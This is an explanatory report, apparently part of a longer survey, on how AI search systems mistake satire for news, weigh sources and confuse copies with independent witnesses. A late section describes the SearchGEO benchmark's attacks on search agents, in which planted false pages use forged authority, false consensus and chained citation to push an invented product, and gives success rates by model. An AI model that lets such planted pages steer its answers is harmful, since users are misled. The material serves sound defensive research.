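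According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, Black marked his article as a prank on the afternoon he published it. The next day he found that a larger national news site had taken the story, and he failed to get it removed. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reports instead that he added the label only after seeing Google's answer in 2025. The BBC interviewed Black, so its account seems more likely. A listing on Cwmbran Life shows 18 April 2020 beside the publication date, which suggests that Black edited the article that month, but the listing doesn't show what he changed. The headline in that listing has no label.

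On 1 April 2025, Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. The BBC's screenshot shows an article from a learner-driver website below the overview. If the overview relied on that page or another copy, Black's label on the original could not have helped. "Reportedly" is also a weak safeguard because it leaves out who reported the claim and on what day.

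Lateral reading had a better chance of solving this case than close reading, which would probably have failed because the text has so few clues. The story names an organisation that keeps records, so a search agent could look for the record there. Silicon UK did something similar and found a real Guinness entry about roundabouts, for a junction in Hemel Hempstead that links six of them.

### A real agency taken for satire

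A system can also reject a true report because it mistakes the subject for a joke. Elon Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, to cut American government spending. In 2025, a user of the social network Bluesky searched for the number of deaths caused by its cuts, and Google's AI Overview described the department as fictional. Gizmodo's journalists reproduced the result, according to its article *Google Is Telling People DOGE Never Existed*. The overview presented DOGE as part of "political discourse or satire, not a factual government action".

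None of the linked sources supported this answer. The closest was a page by Democrats on the House Budget Committee titled "The So-Called 'DOGE'", which described DOGE as an organisation in the Executive Office of the President, though not a cabinet-level agency. Perhaps the model turned "not a proper department" into "not real", or perhaps the sarcastic title caused the error. Google told Gizmodo that the answer was clearly wrong and broke its policies on civic information, but did not explain the cause.

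There is no evidence that Google's limits on satire caused the DOGE error. But the error is a clear case of false rejection, and it shows why a system shouldn't simply become more suspicious. Someone looking for deaths linked to government cuts was told that DOGE didn't exist, which is arguably more harmful than being told about a false record for roundabouts.

### Classifying and explaining satire on request

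Researchers have been building satire classifiers for well over a decade. Early programs counted features such as slang, absurdity and punctuation. More recent ones are small language models trained on labelled examples. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, compared ten such models on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satire and half misleading or manipulated content. The best model classified 87.58% correctly, where guessing would score 50%. That is respectable given that the models saw only the titles, which averaged 83 characters, and not the articles or site names.

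The result has limited bearing on search. The models were tested on separating satire from fake news, while a search system mostly has to separate satire from true reports. Half the test items were satire, a far higher share than most searches would return. Classifiers can also learn to recognize a publication's house style instead of its humor, which helps less when a joke appears in an unfamiliar source.

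The large models behind today's search products have done very well at explaining satire. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site. Four small open models had to identify each article's real-world target and explain how the satire worked. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same for 100 of the *Betoota* articles. All six models could search the web. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

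The researchers also tried a prompt based on the literary idea of an unreliable narrator. They asked the model what the narrator claims, what the author really means, and how the difference between the two produces the joke. The table gives the average marks on the Betoota articles.

| Model | Identifying the target, plain prompt | Explaining the satire, plain prompt | Explaining the satire, narrator prompt |
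|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

The small models often retold the article's invented people and events as if they were real, even though their task was to explain satire. About half their answers got the lowest mark for identifying the satire's target. The narrator prompt improved their explanations, but literary theory probably contributed little, because a prompt with the same four steps and none of the narrator terms usually worked even better.

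Gemini's marks may not be fully reliable, because Gemini had each article and answer but no verified account of the real events behind the joke. Gupta and colleagues had three people mark 50 of one small model's answers. The three agreed well with each other about the target of the satire but poorly about the quality of the explanation. Nobody checked the GPT-5.6 marks in this way. Still, the gap in identifying targets is too wide to be explained by slightly generous marking.

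A model that can explain a Betoota article this well can probably also recognise it as satire, but the experiment did not test that because the prompts had already established that the articles were satirical. A search system that finds the ResFrac page is given no such information.

### Automatic genre identification

Satire detection is part of the wider field of automatic genre identification, which sorts texts by purpose and form instead of subject. A search system could in principle identify the genre of every page before using it, but most classification schemes have no category for satire.

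Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to sort 100 English web texts into nine genres, including news, promotion, opinion and instruction. It labelled 72% correctly without any training for the task, while a smaller model trained on about 1,700 labelled texts managed 67%. The smaller model scored 91% on Slovenian texts from a collection it had trained on, compared with 75% for ChatGPT. An *Onion* article would not have fitted any of the nine genres well, because it has the form of news but a purpose closer to fiction.

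Later work found that models could confuse genre with subject. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, showed models a few examples of two genres and asked them to sort new texts. When the examples and the new texts shared a topic, GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time. With examples from other topics, this fell to 68.8%. Telling the model to look at tone, structure and purpose, and to ignore the topic, raised it to 76.0%. These are old models, but the confusion would matter for a page like ResFrac's, where only the tone suggests that a text about geology is a joke.

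In October 2026, Bournonville, Levy and colleagues released 1,111 web pages in five main languages for training and testing such systems (*Babbar26 main × genre*). They label pages by layout, as articles, lists, landing pages, single items or interactive pages. Two annotators at first agreed on 84.5% of the pages, and on 97.1% after the team clarified its rules. The team achieved this consistency by deliberately leaving intent out of the labels, so an *Onion* story and a *New York Times* report would both count as articles.

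The same dataset marks which parts of each page are main content and which are "noise". For an article, the title, text and pictures are main content, while menus and sidebars are noise. This is sensible for most purposes, but a program trained on these labels to keep only the main content would discard many of the markers that identify a joke.

### Discounting jokes without a prompt

Part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests for language models, comes closest to testing whether models discount satire and jokes. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) based 876 questions in English, French and Spanish on material from satirical sites, including *The Onion*, France's Le Gorafi and Spain's El Mundo Today, and on ironic or misleading forum posts. The questions had a serious tone and did not mention satire. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the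 Rassemblement National won the elections. In the example of a bad answer, the model names Italy, describes a secret agreement and credits the news to *Le Monde*.

Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also graded every answer by majority vote. An answer passed if it did not present the joke as fact. If the question itself assumed something ridiculous, an answer that denied knowledge of the event passed. If the question was reasonable and only the original answer was a joke, any other answer passed, even a wrong one, so the test measures resistance to satire more than accuracy.

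Le Jeune and colleagues' main finding is that 11 of the 17 models became significantly more likely to repeat the satire when told to answer briefly. These models' scores fell by up to 20%. A short answer has little room to explain that a premise is false or that a story comes from a parody site. AI search summaries are short by design, so they may have the same problem, though Phare didn't test any.

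All 17 models answered from memory, without access to web pages. Retrieval might help, because a page from *The Onion* can come with the site's name. It might also make things worse by putting the joke in the model's input and implying that it is relevant to the question. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and Phare left out models that reason at length before answering.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to place satire among retrieved documents and measure how often it ends up in the answer. Such a test could show a model the same joke on its original site, on an unrelated site, and with its date removed. It would also need strange but true reports, so that a model could not pass by rejecting everything odd.

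Some models mistake genuine entertainment news for fake news more often than they do hard news. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models only the text of 1,421 genuine articles about celebrities and 379 genuine hard news articles on subjects such as politics and crime, and asked them whether each article was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and treated the two kinds of news alike.

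Lively writing doesn't seem to be the main reason models reject true entertainment articles. When Lai had 50 entertainment articles rewritten in a more sober style, the share GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%. In a sample of the models' explanations for rejecting true articles, some said that claims about private lives couldn't be verified, and others said that entertainment news was untrustworthy as a genre. Asking DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker corrected about half of its repeated errors, but similar instructions hardly helped GPT-5.2.

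Despite its bias towards rejecting entertainment stories, DeepSeek recognised only 51.3% of a separate set of fake entertainment articles. If a genre is often unreliable, that is a reason to check a particular story, but these models had no way to check, and some rejected true stories anyway.

### Who is best placed to catch a joke

Today's strongest models are very good at explaining satire on request and can probably classify most of it. They are weakest at discounting it, or at least there is the least evidence that they can. This gives some support to Caulfield's case for letting the model judge, since a follow-up question could prompt it to use the skill it already has. For the rocks answer, it might have been enough to ask who had made the recommendation and where. ResFrac's page linked to *The Onion*, so an agent that followed the link would have found the satirical source. But relying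 on follow-up questions leaves the hardest part to users, who can't be expected to ask whether every answer is a joke. The model would have to check for itself when a claim is surprising and has only one apparent source.

The system around the model can catch some satire by checking sources against a list of known parody sites, which doesn't require the model to understand the humour. Such a list would have caught the Cape Breton story, but it would have missed the ResFrac copy and Cwmbran Life, a real local news site that a ratings organisation would be right to treat as one. Black's story needed a label on the individual page and an extraction program that kept both the label and the date. Even then, a label on the original doesn't reach copies that other people have already made.

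Excluding satire completely would also stop a system from answering questions about satire. Someone who has seen a strange headline may want to know whether it came from *The Onion*. The most useful answer to a question about Cape Breton's clocks might mention that a well-known story about a new time zone is a parody. To give these answers, the system has to keep satirical pages and pass on their genre along with their contents.

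Readers can usually catch absurd jokes, but they are much less likely to catch plausible ones. Most people who saw the advice to eat rocks knew that something had gone wrong, probably without opening the link. Journalists in the United States and Pakistan believed the roundabouts story, although checking stories was part of their job. Someone who read about it in Google's overview five years later had less information than those journalists, and the article underneath, on a site for learner drivers, made the same claim.

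## Do models weigh who is speaking?

A system that recognises a page as a serious report must still judge how far to trust its source. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), the main study at the time of how models choose between conflicting pages, found that models favoured pages that closely matched the question. They largely ignored features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Later experiments that label each document with its source show that these names can change a model's answer considerably, though it is less clear whether models use them as a historian would.

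### What the 2024 study tested

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages supporting each answer and took from each page the passage that best matched the question. For Llama 2, one of the five models they tested, this gave 238 questions and 2,208 passages. They gave the model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and it had to answer using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supports. For example, if a passage is paired with eight others, each pair is shown in both orders, and the model gives the passage's answer in 12 of the 16 trials, its win rate is 75%.

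The researchers then edited the passages to see what would raise the win rate. Adding scientific references or more information made no difference or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added a first line stating that the text was about the question.

Models may not be wrong to ignore references, since references misled several historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study. It is more worrying that a page's owner could win more contests just by stating the topic.

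Wan and colleagues left out each page's web address, date and headings, so a model often couldn't distinguish a regulator's page from a trade association's. The missing details also mattered in some disputes. For instance, the answer to whether Florida panthers are close to extinction depends on when the page was written. The experiment shows that style had little effect on these models, but not how they would treat a named source.

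### Invented sources for invented facts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, designed an experiment in which a model could use only the source to choose between conflicting facts. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a budget, to another plausible value, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. The model saw two small tables that differed in one detail and had to choose between them. Because the entities were fictional, the model could not rely on its training, and neither table was better written.

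The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download.

To measure the effect of a source, Schuster and colleagues asked each question with and without source names and compared the probabilities the model gave to answer A:

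source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose two tables disagree about a woman's nationality. Without sources, the model gives answer A a probability of 0.44 and answer B 0.36, with the rest going to irrelevant words. Dividing 0.44 by the total of 0.80 gives P(A) = 0.55. The researchers then attribute A to a civil registry and B to a social media account, and the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27, so P(A) rises to 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.55, or 15 percentage points in the registry's favour. The subtraction removes any preference for answer A that was present without the sources. Models also tend to favour a particular position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

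All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Personal details such as age, sex and academic title had only weak effects.

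This looks like a ranking by type of name, since an invented newspaper has no record of accuracy. But Schuster and colleagues also matched the government agencies to the subject, so a civil registry might be the source for a person's details. A real registry would have access to someone's date of birth, while nothing connected the named individuals to the facts they supplied. The ranking could therefore reflect how likely each source was to know the fact. A version that attributed the date of birth to a fisheries agency would help separate the two explanations.

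### What models say about sources and what they do

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the replies with the models' choices between tables in 195 cases (15 contrasts for each of the 13 models). In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it was in the opposite direction. For instance, two models favoured facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked.

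Wan and colleagues had similarly found little relation between how convincing models rated a passage and its win rate. This is a problem for Caulfield's suggestion of asking a model whether a journal is respected. The reply may be correct, but it doesn't show how much weight the model will give the journal when it writes an answer.

Models also rarely declined to choose. In one version of the experiment, they could reply that the question couldn't be answered, which was the best reply when two equally plausible tables had no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables named their sources. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50% when there were no sources. Most models still ranked the source types in the same order when they had this option.

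### A weak source that appears twice

The preference for government agencies was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from an agency with a conflicting version that several social media accounts agreed on, and varied how the accounts' version appeared.

| Social media evidence against one government table | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different accounts | 33.90 |
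| One table, credited to both accounts | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same account | 30.04 |

When two social media accounts each had a table, every model sided with them over the agency. The models were mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of accounts. They still preferred the agency when a single table was credited to both accounts, and showing one account's table twice changed the result almost as much as adding a second account's table did. People have a related weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to them if they have seen it before.

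The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models. The first copy, called the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each table once. The second, the student, saw the same conflict both with and without a repeated table, and training pushed its answers towards the teacher's. The quantity that training reduced was

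loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Most of the weight is on the second term, which penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The first term keeps its other preferences from drifting.

This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was set against a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples had used only newspapers and individuals, so the effect extended to new types of source. But the method trains a model to be consistent, so a model that started with a bad ranking of sources would learn to keep it.

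The experiment has other limits. The models answered without first writing out their reasoning, and they read tidy tables instead of web pages. Schuster and colleagues also did not test the commercial models behind the main search products, so the effects may differ in size in those products.

### Labels for human and machine authors

A name can also affect which page a model cites for an answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and a set of retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer and cite their source. Some passages were written by people, and others were model rewrites that kept the same information. The researchers labelled each passage as human or machine writing, then swapped the labels.

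The table shows what share of Llama 3's citations pointed to the right passage on one of the two question sets.

| Author of the passage with the answer | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person (other passages by a model) | 53.5% | 59.9% | 44.8% |
| A model (other passages by people) | 49.2% | 45.4% | 57.2% |

In both rows, Llama 3 cited the right passage more often when it was labeled as human-written, whether or not the label was true. GPT-4 and Mistral showed the same bias, though it was smaller in GPT-4. The accuracy of Llama 3's answers hardly changed, differing by less than three percentage points between true and swapped labels. The main harm is to the reader, who may follow a citation to a page that doesn't contain the answer.

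Earlier studies found that models favour text written by other models. Abolghasemi and colleagues offer their result as a competing explanation to consider, since explicit labels made models favour text marked as human-written. Labels are also easy to fake, because anyone can put a person's name on machine-written text.

### Preferences among real publishers

A model may have learned a lot about real publishers in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small. The researchers showed each model two news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that consistently picked one outlet must have been responding to the name. The larger models had stronger preferences and mostly agreed on which outlets they preferred.

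Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the left, centre and right. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another and swapped them between articles in others. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under one of those outlets' names.

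Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference, and sometimes strengthened it. Telling them what to prioritise worked better in a separate shopping task. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. This is some evidence that they consider whether a source suits the subject. Their treatment of a news outlet's age was harder to defend, because the weight they gave it depended on whether the prompt said how old the outlet was or when it was founded, though the two are equivalent.

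Models also treated different forms of a publisher's name alike when the forms looked similar, and Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. The American College of Pediatricians, for example, has gained a lot from a name that resembles a better-known institution's. When a genuine form of a publisher's name looked different, models could favor the publisher less. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its handle on the social network X.

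It is unclear where these preferences come from. The researchers counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared more often than the BBC and CNN, which ranked high.

### Ratings of news sites

A preference for a publisher is most useful if it reflects the publisher's record of accuracy. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this by asking models to rate news sites from their web addresses alone. The 2025 revision covers nine models and 7,523 sites. The models scored each site from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if they didn't know it. The researchers compared these scores with ratings combined from six sets of expert judgements, including NewsGuard's.

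Yang and Menczer measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the sites in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average agreement with one another was 0.79. Their agreement with the experts was only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, and that they agree because they were trained on much the same text. If so, when nine models give a site a good rating, their ratings may all reflect the same descriptions of it.

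Models had particular trouble with obscure sites. Larger models more often reported that a site was unfamiliar, while smaller ones were more likely to rate it anyway. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Readers most need help with obscure sites because few people have heard of them.

Compared with the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models also favored left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* found a similar pattern in models' answers, with ChatGPT and Claude citing the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN far more than Fox News or the *New York Post*. Expert ratings can themselves be biased, so *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) also compares models' ratings of 47 outlets with the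 opinions of different political camps.

A site's text doesn't necessarily give a model more information about the publisher's record. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had three models judge the reliability of 2,302 news outlets from their homepages. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets NewsGuard considers unreliable. However, GPT-4o mini also rated 33% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with others.

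The models' explanations cited neutral language, factual reporting and local news for good ratings, and sensationalism and conspiracy theories for bad ones. These clues are often useful, but they reveal little about whether an outlet corrects its errors, which NewsGuard also checks. The later journal version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), warns of a shift from reasoning by standards to "pattern-based approximation".

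An article in Scientific American argues that human readers consider an outlet's history and that language models cannot. That seems too strong, since GPT-4o cited Reuters' long history of reliable news when Yang and Menczer asked about the agency. But this is a general reputation rather than a record of particular errors and what the publisher did about them. Some researchers try to get closer to such a record. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* bases its questions to models on the criteria professional fact-checkers use, and media background checks give a model a written account of the outlet.

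### Could the author know, and would they tell the truth?

Even an accurate record wouldn't settle whether to believe a particular statement. A hotel lobby group may be an excellent source on the number of hotel rooms in California and a poor one on the effects of a higher minimum wage. The historian's questions about knowledge and motive still apply, and psychologists make a similar distinction. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes vigilance towards a source as judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. However, that study tests how models respond to pressure from users, not how they judge documents.

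The closest test of motive comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*. They used a psychological model in which a speaker weighs the listener's benefit against their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a completely altruistic one. Suppose an adviser can recommend fund X, worth 2 to the client and 10 to the adviser, or fund Y, worth 8 to the client and nothing to the adviser. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, X scores 2.8 and Y scores 7.2, so the friend recommends Y. For a salesman with λ = 0.2, X scores 8.4 and Y scores 1.6, so he recommends X. A sensible listener takes these incentives into account and learns little about X's quality from the salesman's recommendation.

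In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from the recommendation. They then compared each model's opinion of the product with the opinion the formula predicts from the model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o. It was lower for models that reason at length before answering, at 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

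The skill mostly disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three models about the products, the channels and the deals. No correlation was higher than 0.19. The fit was worse for longer transcripts, which suggests that other details distracted the models. All the speakers were paid, so the models also had less variation in motive to detect. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 comparisons, but never above 0.31.

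These correlations measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another, so a model that wrongly trusted a dishonest channel could still score well if it believed the channel's praise. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people do respond to this kind of information, finding scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded. A search agent would first have to find out who funded the research, whereas Wu and colleagues' models didn't have to look for anything.

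Wu and colleagues leave competence to future work. Khan and colleagues' result for medical papers comes closer, but it concerns whether a journal covers a field, not whether an author was in a position to know a fact. This difference matters even for the most trusted types of source. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed ranking that puts newspapers above individuals would place *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

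No published test seems to measure whether a search system applies both of the historian's questions to a retrieved page. Such a test would have to keep the source the same and change the statement. For example, it could compare the British officer's admission that he lost control of his troops at Lexington with a boast about their discipline. It could then attribute the admission to an officer who was in London that day. A system that weighed only the type of source would treat all three statements alike.

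## Can a system tell independent witnesses from copies?

A source may be well placed to know a fact and still add nothing to what another source has already reported. Historians count all copies of one original as a single witness. To see why, suppose a report of an event is three times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. One report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 3, and three reporters who each found out for themselves multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If two of the three copied the first, their reports would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the three reports together still multiply them by only 3.

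Suppose a claim has a one in ten chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report triples those odds. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. Three copies of the same report raise them only to 3 to 9, or 25%. A system that mistakes the copies for independent reports will be fairly confident of a claim that is probably false.

Many sources are only partly independent. A newspaper that phones the fire brigade before reprinting an agency's story has done some checking, so its version is stronger evidence than a copy but weaker than a separate investigation. Independence also depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another.

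Even experts looking for forgery can mistake dependent evidence for independent evidence. In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had compared pages from the diaries with supposed samples of Hitler's writing and concluded that the same person wrote both. They were right, but that person was Konrad Kujau, who had forged the diaries and some of the samples. The writing would be expected to match whether Hitler or Kujau had written both sets of pages, so the match was little evidence that the diaries were real. The experts' agreement added little, because they had relied on the same tainted samples. Within two weeks, the West German Federal Archives exposed the forgery with chemical tests, which found postwar materials in the paper and bindings.

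### How much of the news is copied

Search results contain many copies made with no intent to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical texts and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many near-copies were missing from it.

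They also sorted 150 matched pairs by the reason for the match. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed the text from elsewhere. Another eight reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Search results can therefore list five newspapers that all carry the same reporter's work.

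### False agreement in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what happens when somebody fakes agreement between sources. Their test, SearchGEO, released in June 2026, covers 13 models and has 44 tasks, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Most tasks ask for a recommendation, such as which password manager to use. For each task, the researchers invented a product or service for false pages to promote.

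The models ran their own searches. A program answered with up to ten real Google results saved earlier, replacing one or three of them with false pages. Searches further from the original question returned live results with no false pages, which gave the models a chance to look elsewhere. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the invented product. Every model also did all 44 tasks without false pages, and none of those 572 answers recommended the product, so the false pages must have caused the recommendations in the attacks.

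Three of the attacks imitate evidence that a historian would value. In forged authority, one page appears to come from an institution or an expert. This defeats the test of authorship, which would involve checking whether anyone else has heard of the institution. In false consensus, three pages of different kinds agree without mentioning one another, as independent witnesses might. This defeats the comparison of witnesses, because all three pages have the same hidden author. In chained citation, one page is presented as authoritative, a second cites it, and a third cites both. Tracing what each page copies would show that the three pages amount to a single source.

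On average, forged authority succeeded in 14.2% of cases, false consensus in 24.8% and chained citation in 37.2%. The table shows the average and six of the 13 models.

| Model | Forged authority | False consensus | Chained citation | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
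| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The last column is lower than the others might suggest because it includes attacks that hid text from human visitors or put the claim only in the search snippet, and these rarely worked. All the rates apply only when the false pages have already reached the search results, so they don't show how often this would happen to an ordinary user.

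Chained citation was on average the stronger of the two attacks that used three pages. By the historian's rule it should have been the weaker, because its citations reveal that everything rests on one source. Those citations did not protect most of the models. False consensus worked on Kimi K2.6 in one of 44 tasks, and chained citation worked in 13. This doesn't prove that the models counted each citation as a new witness, since the chain also started with an apparent authority. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend an unfamiliar product only when they find both an authority and some agreement.

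### Repeated pages and distinct pages

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. With one, two and three distinct pages in the false consensus, the success rate was 39%, 55% and 77%. Chained citation followed the same pattern. When they repeated a single institutional page instead, the rate stayed roughly flat, so Gemini 3 Flash apparently discounted a page it had already seen. The historian's rule also requires asking whether pages that look different have one origin, and the model did this badly.

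The flat result seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that 13 smaller open models moved strongly towards a claim when the same account's table appeared twice. An experiment by Metales and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

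| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that all are reprints of one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

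Some of the difference comes from the models. Repetition by one outlet tripled phi4's acceptance rate but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Model size can't be the whole explanation, though, because this repetition had no effect on Llama 3.2, the smallest model Metales and colleagues tested. In Schuster and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 was one of 13 models that repetition did affect, although Metales and colleagues used a compressed version of it.

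The task probably matters as well. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two equally plausible facts and measured small changes in probability, so they could detect even a slight bias towards repeated text. In SearchGEO, a slight bias changes the result only if it makes the model recommend the invented product over everything in the genuine results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much as Gemini 3 Flash did in SearchGEO. Identical text from three outlets made little difference to how often it accepted a claim, and the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. When the three texts were worded differently, it accepted the claim every time. It seems to have treated varied wording as a sign of independence, which is unreliable now that anyone can have a language model reword a text. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when identical reports carried the names of Reuters, the Associated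 Press and the BBC than when the outlets were unknown, which suggests some sensitivity to copying in that case.

The models still did not count sources correctly, even with a note about the copying. Three reprints are worth as much as one report, so the note should have returned Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to about 64%. Instead, the model accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims about invented people when they came with the same note. It treated a note that the story had only one source as a warning about the story itself. Llama 3.2 and phi4 largely ignored the note.

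Paraphrases of a single document can persuade a model more than distinct documents do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested four models on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model first answered from memory and then read up to ten web documents that disagreed with its answer. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70% to 77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases changed more as the number grew.

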